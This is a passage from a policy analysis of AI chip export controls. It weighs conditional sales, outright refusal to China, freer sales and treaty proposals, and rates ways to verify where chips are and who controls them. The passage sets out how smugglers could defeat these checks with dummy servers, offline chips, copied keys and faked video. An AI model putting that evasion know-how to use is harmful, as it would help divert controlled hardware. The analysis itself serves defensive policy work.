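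### Who checks, and whom the terms bind

In the trade argument, the United States sets the conditions and can change them, as it did several times between 2023 and 2026. Exporters gather most of the evidence, and BIS decides how to respond. Foreign buyers can influence the terms only by lobbying. Belfield would have an international agency monitor companies and data centres, at first remotely and eventually perhaps with inspectors on site. He expects this to take a long time, because the IAEA didn't settle its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

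O'Keefe thinks governments are too protective of their AI industries to let an international body regulate them directly. Under his proposal, members would agree on common standards and each would enforce them at home. Experts from a central organisation would carry out inspections, members would evaluate one another, and powerful states would contribute intelligence. This is easier to negotiate than Belfield's agency, but it relies more on good faith. O'Keefe admits that a government might go easy on a favoured national company, or build frontier systems of its own and be reluctant to regulate itself.

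Both treaty plans would oblige the United States to regulate its own AI developers. The November rule does not, and it even exempts American-owned data centres in Malaysia from the licence that the Johor firm needs. It is less clear who could hold the United States to its promise. Cutting off chips would hurt Malaysia much more than the United States, whose companies design them. The Netherlands makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of those chips, so the allies have some leverage. But they would be using it against the country many of them depend on for their defence. Belfield also counted the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI among the foundations of his scheme, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

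Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in binding the suppliers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to build it safely, so they want to stop its development, possibly for decades. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If the Johor firm's 4,000 chips were H200s running at full speed, they would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about three days. They would take nearly ten months to reach 10²⁶, the level at which several governments, by Belfield's account, had decided to apply extra scrutiny.

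This plan focuses mainly on monitoring chips, with access to them only a secondary incentive to join. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would track down the chips already in circulation, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. These rules would apply to an American cloud company as much as to the Johor firm. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. States that stayed outside would face export controls and possibly sanctions, and the plan allows for stronger action against anyone close to building superintelligence.

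### How good the checks have to be

The trade argument holds even if the checks are quite poor. Location tracking that stopped half the smuggling would still be worth having, provided BIS didn't approve so many extra sales that smuggling returned to its earlier level. The treaty plans need more reliable checks, because a member that accepts burdensome regulation wants to know that non-members aren't secretly buying the same chips.

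Belfield's plan allows for small leaks, since a few hundred stray chips won't train a frontier model. In 2024 he wrote that most assessments found diversion to be relatively small. But the CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China that year, enough to fill the Johor hall 35 times. If that estimate is anywhere near right, a threat to withhold chips would mean little until the tracking in Belfield's early phases worked well. O'Keefe's plan also requires members to know whether other governments are honestly enforcing the rules at home, which they can't learn from chip signals. He says nobody knows whether monitoring and enforcement are possible at a cost that states would accept.

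The ban on superintelligence needs the most reliable checks, because Scher and colleagues think a single hidden project could be fatal. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could own unmonitored, would take about a week at full speed to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. After three more years at that rate, sixteen chips could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ model in about a month. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. The research restrictions would be the hardest part of their plan to verify, and they suggest relying on whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers.

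### Whether a rival can join

Every version of the argument assumes that buyers want American chips enough to accept the terms. In the trade version, this assumption is in tension with the warning about Chinese competition. The CAIS briefing argues that broad restrictions push buyers towards Chinese chips, but also that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, against an estimated Chinese demand of 1.8 million for Nvidia's H20 alone. If Chinese chips are that scarce, American firms lose sales under broad restrictions but Huawei gains few of them. If Chinese chips become plentiful, a buyer who dislikes the tracker can buy those instead. The case for conditions is strongest between these extremes, when American chips are attractive enough that buyers will accept checks, but foreign alternatives are good enough that refusing to sell would lose many sales to competitors.

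China is the hardest buyer for the treaty plans. Belfield expects his agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because of mistrust over espionage. He still thinks his agreement would treat China better than the 2024 controls, because China could earn access by giving assurances that others could verify. O'Keefe leaves membership open, but warns that if China builds its own chip industry, the plan would be much weaker without China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes a bolder approach: sell more widely and build the conditions into the hardware, so that even an adversary could use the chips only within limits. That requires hardware that can withstand a state with years to take it apart. CNAS, which favours such mechanisms, says commercial versions aren't usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

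American specialists on China mostly don't want to offer it chips in return for cooperation on safety. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, favours talks on testing models for extreme risks but thinks Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to that year's Geneva talks to discuss dangers, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also keep export controls out of the talks.

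China may be losing interest in the offer as well. Chip controls hardly came up when Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing feeling less urgency about getting the controls eased as it tries to become self-sufficient. This makes a chips-for-safety bargain hard to time, because China would concede the most for chips while it can't make good ones, which is when Washington is least willing to sell them.

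Scher and colleagues avoid this problem because their agreement depends on both governments fearing superintelligence more than they fear each other, not on China wanting American chips. They concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

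## Two cases against conditions: refuse the sale, or sell freely

Conditions have little appeal for anyone who thinks a buyer shouldn't have the chips at all. The two leaders of the Senate Banking Committee take roughly that view of China. Their opening remarks at the 3 December 2026 testimony of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appear in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had not met an American of either party who would let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States.

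Chip companies and their trade associations, which favour freer sales, also object to conditions. They think trackers, certificates and licences will drive away more honest customers than smugglers.

### Refusing China outright

The fullest argument for refusal is McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a response to the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales. McGuire worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. McGuire argues that the most likely buyers are cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and AI developers such as DeepSeek, which have documented ties to China's military and security services. The US Defense Department lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". Under the rule, an exporter selling to Tencent must certify that Tencent will not let the military use the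 chips, and the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that an exporter knowingly made a false certification.

Even with perfect inspection, chip sales could help China's military, because computing is general-purpose and one chip can stand in for another. Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen buys 4,000 H200s and keeps every promise it made about them. It now needs fewer Chinese-made chips, which leaves more for a military laboratory to buy, so the army could end up with more computing than before. McGuire expects a similar effect abroad. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres outside China, so Chinese companies would use their American chips at home and could build overseas with Chinese chips that were "less needed inside China". This argument depends on Chinese chips being scarce. If Huawei could make as many as anyone wanted, the laboratory would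 already have its chips, and the sale would change little.

McGuire estimates that the cap on H200 exports, set at half of American sales, would allow about a million chips, raising the AI computing China installed in 2026 by 250 percent over what its own chips could provide. CNAS (2026) put the cap at almost 900,000 chips, more than twice the expected output of Chinese factories that year. McGuire also worries about precedent. If officials applied the same formula to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of them, and the increase that year would be over 1,000 percent. Supporters of conditions can answer that BIS chose the cap and can lower it. Nvidia has also stopped selling H200s under its licences for now and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

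A seller can't recall a chip, either. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that BIS has "almost zero leverage" after delivery. Nobody can switch off an H200 remotely, and a company that can buy several hundred thousand chips in one order may not need another, so the threat of refusing the next order may not deter it. McGuire thinks the January terms are better than none but create "a false sense of security" while authorising a very large trade.

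Licensing in small batches would partly address this. Offline licences, which a buyer has to keep renewing, would do more. But chip designers would have to build them into future products, and Chinese engineers would then have years to try to defeat them.

Both think tanks are open to verification. CNAS wrote the 2024 proposal to reward chips with location checks, and Erich Grunewald, who described verification methods with Avellar, has worked at IAPS. Their doubts here are about China. According to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, checking users and uses is "nearly impossible" once chips are there, because people inside the country can move or share them without the exporter knowing. That may not apply to Malaysia, where an American auditor is much more likely to get into the building.

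### Refusal as a bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) combines refusal with conditions. Republican Jim Banks introduced it in April with Warren, Tom Cotton and three other senators. BIS would have to deny every licence to sell chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba or North Korea, or with an ultimate parent there. The ban would also cover any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H200's, so Nvidia couldn't avoid it by designing a somewhat slower chip for China.

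BIS could still license the H200 itself, but it would first have to send Congress the application and wait at least 30 days. It would also have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensured that the buyer did not, and never would, support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. If the country's laws oblige companies to help its security services, as China's do, BIS would have to explain how the licence terms dealt with that. If McGuire and IAPS are right, no official could honestly sign that certification for a Chinese buyer, so this part of the bill would also amount to refusal.

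American companies operating in most other countries would face conditions instead. They could ship their own chips there without a licence if they kept control of them, had most of their computing in the United States, screened their customers, and submitted to a yearly audit or attestation.

On 3 December Scott agreed to attach a version of the bill to the annual defence act, along with the Chip Security Act and a bill on chip-making equipment. According to Faisal, this version would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whereas the April text had no end date. Warren, who backs all three bills, summed them up as no chips for China, no equipment to make them, and a rule that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

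The tags are there because refusing to sell chips to China doesn't keep them all out. At the hearing that day, Huang told Scott he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). A ban removes the need for checks in China, but to enforce it the United States still has to know what happens to chips in other places, such as Johor, Malaysia. Cotton sponsors both the ban and the tracking bill.

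Refusing all sales would also work against Belfield's idea of letting China earn access, since a government that will be refused whatever it does has one less reason to let inspectors in.

### Selling with fewer strings

Hardly anyone in the American debate wants no controls. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington (ITIF 2025) agrees that the government should keep advanced chips out of Chinese military systems. But it objected when the Trump administration restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, arguing that such controls make room for Chinese competitors. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the restriction.

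The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Say no to veto* adds that lost sales mean less money for research on the next generation of chips, and that Beijing responded to earlier bans by discouraging purchases of foreign chips. The second point complicates the case for selling, because if Beijing steers companies towards Chinese chips anyway, lifting the restrictions may not win the market back. The companies seem keener to buy foreign chips, since they had reportedly ordered about two million H200s by the time McGuire wrote.

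Much depends on whether access to American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the government to answer that question in a report to Congress, but under the April text the ban would begin before the report was written.

Huang defended the argument in Nvidia's licence applications that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. Generals plausibly wouldn't want to rely on an enemy for replacements, but they could still use whatever chips they had. Nvidia's assurance that nobody can switch its chips off remotely gives them one less reason not to use them.

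### What checks cost

Much of the industry's lobbying has been against checks on exported chips, especially the Chip Security Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that tracking functions would need extra components and power, and that even a slight loss of speed matters in a system with thousands of chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that major design changes take two to three years, whereas the original bill allowed 180 days. In a March statement opposing the bill, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) warned that rushing into "complex, costly, and unproven" features could undermine global trust in American chips.

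Supporters of the bill reply that no redesign is needed. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip can't be far away. The method uses functions that recent Nvidia chips already have, and it needs no shutdown switch. It would take 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or at most about $12.5 million a year. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in one recent quarter from its less advanced chips in China alone. Exporters would also have to pay for audits and compliance staff.

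Waiting for a licence may cost a seller more than any tracker would. In January 2025 Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule a "200+ page regulatory morass", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. Six companies that support the Chip Security Act predicted in a letter to congressional leaders that tracking would bring "faster export approvals" and larger sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. BIS has not promised to approve exports faster.

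### The Clipper chip

Critics who expect built-in controls to create security holes often cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. The government kept a copy of each chip's unique key, split between two agencies. With every call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which police could use to decode the conversation if they obtained both halves of the key. Only one commercial phone included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and political support collapsed. CSIS says European and Asian firms marketed rival products on privacy grounds.

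In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. The receiving chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to decide whether the access field was genuine. A caller's computer could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and the call would then go ahead with encryption that the police could not open. Blaze had shown that users could lock the government out. The Center describes something closer to the reverse, a flaw that let unauthorised people in through the backdoor. The Clipper chip is therefore a better precedent for buyers cheating a tracker than for hackers breaking in through one.

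The Center fears that hackers could still exploit a flaw in the tracking function to locate or disable chips in military systems, because American and allied customers use the same chips as foreign buyers. Nvidia's August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, lists MRI machines and air-traffic radar among the equipment that contains its processors, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

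The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch or a backdoor, as Transformer points out, and CSIS notes that the Commerce Department would have to ensure that any mechanism created no exploitable weakness. Critics worry that further requirements would follow, since supporters who promise that they want only location checks today can't bind a later Congress. The original bill would have had officials study ways to change how smuggled chips work. A later version raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what chips are computing, according to Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council in DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*.

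Nvidia has changed its position. In an August post, it accepted software that runs with "the user's knowledge and consent" and rejected controls wired into the chip. Fleet Intelligence is also software, but Nvidia now plans to make it compulsory for overseas neoclouds. According to Stanciuc, the company also says that lawmakers and the administration should set the limits on chip sales to countries of concern.

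A year earlier Nvidia had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and the SIA had also opposed it. The act passed the Senate, but Congress dropped it from the 2025 defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House, as Lawfare recounts. At the December hearing Banks reminded Huang of this and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?"

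### Whose chip is it after the sale?

A chip that sends data to someone in America may worry a foreign buyer even if it is never hacked. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) reports that the regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and that American experts had revealed that Nvidia already had "mature" technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) connected the complaint to Cotton's bill. In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor giving someone remote access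 or control.

Critics of the bill take the episode to show that merely proposing a tracker can reduce sales, since Congress hadn't passed the bill and Nvidia had designed the H20 without a tracker. But this also suggests that Beijing's complaint had little to do with what was in the chip. Chinese regulators were already steering companies towards domestic suppliers, and although a rumour about a remote switch gave them a good reason, they might well have found another.

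Friendlier governments are a better test, though most of the evidence on their views comes second-hand from Americans. Flynn, whose members sell the technology, says allies increasingly worry about its security, privacy and reliability, and that some are replacing American software with open-source alternatives. He predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free". CSIS compares the problem to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because its software gives America control over it and partly because its cost is rising. But data centres have fewer alternatives to Nvidia than governments have to the F-35.

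Measuring the delay in a chip's replies partly answers the privacy objection, because it gives a rough distance and reveals nothing about the chip's work. It doesn't settle the question of sovereignty, because officials in Washington would still decide whether chips on Malaysian soil are in the right place. The Malaysian government may object to that however little data leaves Johor. CSIS suggests making the checks voluntary and giving buyers who accept them an easier path to American technology, but the Johor firm needs a licence either way, so it might not feel free to refuse.

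### What would have to be true

Some of these disagreements are about priorities, but many are about facts. The sharpest is over whether Chinese-made chips will stay scarce, because refusing sales does the most good if they do, and selling freely is most urgent if they don't.

Conditions on exports make sense if:

- sellers can find out who controls the chips and what they are used for, as well as where they are, at a cost honest buyers will accept;
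- the checks make smuggling expensive enough to put many smugglers off;
- BIS approves more sales when the evidence is good, and sellers and officials stop supply when it is bad.

Offering chips in return for AI regulation makes sense if:

- inspectors can tell whether a government is really enforcing the rules on its own developers;
- frontier models go on needing far more chips than anyone can smuggle;
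- members would cut off a state that broke the terms, including a friendly one;
- the suppliers keep their lead for as long as it takes to build the inspection system.

Refusing China outright makes sense if:

- China can't make enough good chips of its own for years;
- few of the refused chips reach Chinese companies anyway, through smuggling or renting;
- nobody can reliably keep the military away from chips inside China, or from the Chinese chips that American ones replace.

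Selling with few or no conditions makes sense if:

- tracking and licensing drive away more buyers than they reassure;
- those buyers have somewhere else to go, or soon will;
- access to American chips slows down China's own chip industry;
- ordinary investigations can catch the most dangerous buyers without any help from the chips.

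## Can a supplier know where a chip is and who controls it?

The case for export conditions depends first on whether a seller can find out where its chips are and who controls them. Avellar and Grunewald describe eight ways to check this, all of which BIS, exporters or outside auditors could start using within about a year.

Avellar and Grunewald rate each method by how reliably it would reveal a violation by three kinds of opponent: well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up to resell chips to barred buyers. "High" means all three would find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" means an opponent with moderate resources could evade it alone. The ratings are based on the two authors' judgement rather than tests.

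| Method | Effectiveness | Access the buyer must give |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | None beyond existing records |
| On-site inspection | High | Entry to the building |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Remote, after installation |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Remote |
| Random return requests | High | Limited: the buyer sends chips out |
| Delay-based location | High | None |
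| Ownership screening | Medium | None |
| Audits of ownership screening | Medium | None |

### Following the paperwork

A checker can trace documents without visiting the site. For the Johor sale, they would pick some of the 4,000 chips at random and check that the names, quantities and destination agree across the licence, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement. They would then compare these with records from the companies that moved the chips, such as the airline's waybill and the warehouse's receipts. If the licence covers 4,000 chips for Johor and the warehouse there signed for 2,500, then 1,500 are unaccounted for. American exporters already file shipment details electronically with the government before goods leave. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

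A smuggler can forge documents, and even honest ones cover chips only up to delivery. A warehouse receipt shows that the chips reached Johor in March but not whether they were still there in April, so the low rating seems right. Still, the paperwork gives everyone else a list of the serial numbers that should be in the building. BIS's own records are a poor substitute because they show what exporters have shipped over time, not what a site holds now.

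### Going to look

Before an on-site inspection, the firm would send its inventory, a map of its server racks, its shipping logs, and the names of the staff who would accompany the inspectors. The inspectors would then check a random sample of serial numbers, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies. Because these visits take a lot of labour, Avellar and Grunewald would keep them for high-risk exports.

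The sample can be quite small. Suppose the Johor firm has secretly sold 200 of its chips, or 5 percent. If an inspector picks a serial number at random, there is a 95 percent chance that the chip is still there. The chance that 59 chips picked this way are all there is 0.95 to the 59th power, or just under 5 percent. So an inspector who checks 59 chips has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. As a rule of thumb, the number to check for the same chance is three divided by the missing share, so if only 1 percent of the chips were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300.

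The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips depends little on the size of the site. Fifty-nine checks would be about as likely to reveal that 5 percent of the chips were missing from a data centre with 100,000, but 5 percent there is 5,000 chips. To be equally sure of noticing 200 missing chips, an inspector would have to check about 1,500.

The inspector also has to spread the checks across servers. AI chips usually come eight to a server, and a thief is likely to take whole servers. If so, checking all 64 chips in eight servers has only about a 34 percent chance of finding that any are missing, a lower chance than checking one chip in each of 59 servers.

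These checks work only if the inspector can tell a real chip from a dummy. Prosecutors in the 2026 Super Micro smuggling case allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers on them. If an inspector recognises only half of such dummies, 59 checks have about a 78 percent chance of finding one. If the inspector recognises none, more checks won't help. Avellar and Grunewald recommend examining the stickers for tampering and testing whether the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity through attestation, a signed statement that the chip's own security hardware produces. This takes longer than reading a label, but with a random sample the inspector would need to do it only a few dozen times.

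### Watching by video

An inspector could check a data centre by video instead of travelling to it. The data centre could install fixed cameras, each in view of at least one other, so that another camera would film anyone who tampered with one. The IAEA already monitors nuclear material in a similar way, using cameras in containers that reveal tampering. Or an employee could carry a camera through the hall while the inspector gives directions.

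Avellar and Grunewald worry that AI-generated video could show a full hall in place of an empty one. They suggest that auditors make unpredictable requests, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. They also want cameras that sign their footage, so that an auditor can tell which device recorded it. These precautions make it much harder to fake a hall, but they don't address realistic dummies in a real hall. An auditor on a video call can't touch a server to feel whether it is running, but could ask for attestation remotely.

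### Asking for a chip back

A return request tests whether the owner can still retrieve a particular chip. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by a courier such as DHL to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The Johor firm could take a chip out of its rack and have it in Kuala Lumpur the next day. If the chip were in Shenzhen, someone would have to get it back to Malaysia in time to send it. Staff receiving the chip would check that it was genuine, since a cheat could move a serial number from one chip to another. They would then return the chip to its owner.

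Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add only a little to the swapping data centres already do. They cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the Johor firm would replace about 18 of its 4,000 chips a year. To reach the 59 checks in the example above, BIS would have to request about five chips a month, more than three times the firm's usual rate. The burden would be light only if BIS drew its sample from all the controlled chips in Malaysia, so that each firm received a few requests a year. That sample would reveal large-scale smuggling in the country but could easily miss a single dishonest firm.

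The registry doesn't exist yet, and it would need information from foreign resellers. Diplomatic posts would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Timing a reply

Supporters of the Chip Security Act favour delay-based location, a speed-of-light check. Satellite positioning is an alternative, but GPS signals often can't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains.

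The trusted servers, called landmarks, are at known locations. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, typically an unpredictable random number. The chip signs this challenge with a secret key its manufacturer built in and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the landmark records how long the round trip took. An AI chip usually relies on the ordinary processor beside it to pass these messages, so the design has to prevent that processor from signing the challenge itself.

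Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the signed reply arrives one millisecond after the landmark sent the challenge, the signal has travelled at most 200 km round trip, so the chip is at most 100 km from the landmark. The maximum distance in kilometres is 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore is 40 km from the hall in Johor. The fastest possible reply through fibre would take 0.4 milliseconds. Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the actual reply might take 1.5 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 150 km of the landmark. That circle covers southern Johor, all of Singapore and the nearest Indonesian islands, so the measurement can't confirm that the chip is in Malaysia, but it does rule out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and 17 even by a radio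 link at the speed of light.

If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor behind a slow connection. Timing can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one. Even a landmark in Hong Kong couldn't rule out Shenzhen if it received slow replies, because whoever runs the chip's server can add delay. A seller therefore wants landmarks close to where chips are supposed to be. Using several landmarks narrows the possible location, since the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

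*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design paper informed by interviews with seven academics, describes how to handle ordinary network problems. Landmark servers first measure the delays between one another. Because the distances between them are known, these measurements show how delay relates to distance in that region. Each landmark then pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply time, because congestion can only make a reply slower. Officials would treat a chip as suspicious only if readings looked wrong for hours or days. Taiwan and South Korea would need landmarks spaced especially close together because their borders are so close to restricted countries.

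### How accurate it is

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say the method is accurate to about 50 miles (Center for AI Safety Action Fund) or 60 miles (Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*). These figures are close to the design paper's median error of under 100 km, which comes from research on ordinary internet computers. The paper cites 2022 work by Kohls and colleagues that achieved 100 km accuracy in Europe with 80 landmarks. Southeast Asia's networks are different, and cables there take long detours because of the islands, so somebody would have to measure the accuracy there.

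Engineers have run a few trials on AI chips themselves. One team located Nvidia's H100 chips with a prototype that used servers from Google's existing cloud service as landmarks, so a first version may not need purpose-built ones. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a trial that identified rented chips by physical quirks instead of built-in keys. It located a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, but a much older V100, whose nearest usable landmark was further away, only to within 298 km.

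Any of these results could distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, but not one building in Johor from the next. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. If the Johor firm moved 1,000 chips to a Chinese-owned data centre across the road, the readings wouldn't change.

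### What defeats it

The simplest way to defeat the method is never to reply. A smuggled chip can run in a building with no outside connection, and a chip in a crate can't reply at all, so the method can't track chips between the factory and the data centre. The seller then has to judge why a chip isn't replying. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, about 18 of the Johor firm's chips would stop replying each year because they had failed. If 400 stopped in one weekend, an inspector should visit. These checks work only if someone has a list of chips that should be reporting and the terms of sale make the owner account for missing ones.

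A thief who copied a chip's key could have a computer in Johor answer challenges for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal that the chip was not in Johor. AI Frontiers quotes James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, as saying that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and very difficult to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), take the risk more seriously because a smuggler has the chip in hand and can take it apart. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics, and their method matched chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. They would need much larger tests to show that it works across millions of chips.

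Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a buyer could use private fibre to make a chip look closer than it is. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), which the location-technology company wrote with an advocacy group, calls this physically impossible. Who is right depends on how the landmark converts reply time into distance. If a landmark has learned that ordinary traffic takes 20 milliseconds to make a round trip to somewhere 1,000 km away, it will place any chip that replies in 20 milliseconds within 1,000 km. With a nearly straight private line, a chip almost 2,000 km away could reply just as fast. A verifier can avoid this error by assuming that signals travel as fast as physically possible, which widens the circle in which the chip could be. For chips as close to a landmark as Johor is to Singapore, the wider circle still excludes China by a wide margin.

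Someone who took over a landmark could falsify its readings. Other landmarks can check that landmark's position by pinging it, and some designs still work when a few landmarks give false readings.

Given these gaps, the "high" rating looks generous for a state-backed buyer willing to run its chips offline. It makes more sense for a commercial broker who has to explain to the seller every month why the chips aren't responding.

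### Nvidia's version

Nvidia now plans to require overseas neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, a service in which the customer installs a small program on each server. Nvidia originally offered the service to help data centres keep their chips healthy, so the program reports the chips' temperature, power use, faults and configuration. According to Nvidia's technical description, it also collects measurements signed by each chip. Nvidia's attestation service compares these with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relays a Reuters report that the service's location estimate, which relies on signal delay, is about as accurate as guessing from an internet address. Guessing that way usually gives the right country but often the wrong city.

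Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. If the Johor firm's 4,000 chips are H200s, which belong to the earlier Hopper generation, Fleet Intelligence can list and monitor them but can't verify their identity cryptographically. The prototype on the H100, also a Hopper chip, suggests this limit comes from the service, not the hardware.

The customer also controls the installation. A firm that wanted to hide 200 chips could leave the program off the servers that held them, and Nvidia would notice only if it compared the list with its sales records or with what its staff see on post-shipment visits. Checking sales records is fairly easy for chips Nvidia sold directly and much harder for those that passed through resellers. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia hasn't said when overseas neoclouds must comply, which chips the requirement covers, or what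 will happen to operators that refuse.

### Whether it is feasible

Soon after the Chip Security Act was introduced, the chip industry began to question whether tracking would work. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated, according to Transformer. The association repeated those doubts in its March 2026 statement against the bill.

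Representative Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia is quite different. Newsroom America reports that, by his account, when he discussed the details with its representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in its being practical. His account also doesn't make clear whether they meant using signals from the chips or relying on the inspections and company statements that the bill would also accept.

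Independent estimates of how long the technology would take also differed. IAPS thought in 2025 that a system might take as little as six months to introduce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years and expected fairly low precision. Nvidia announced its optional tool in December 2025, so the shorter estimate was closer for a basic version. The longer estimate may still prove right for a version that can withstand determined cheating, which a treaty would need.

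Nvidia has therefore shown that software can estimate a cooperative customer's location. Nobody has shown publicly how well it works when customers try to deceive it, which is a harder test and the one that matters for smuggling. Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. This might deal with chips that don't respond, if the check were built in securely enough.

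### Finding out who owns the buyer

Location readings don't show who controls a chip. Hoefer, a Washington government relations strategist, considers chip tracking fragile and costly for trusted companies, and argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that Congress should focus instead on vetting customers and overseeing resellers.

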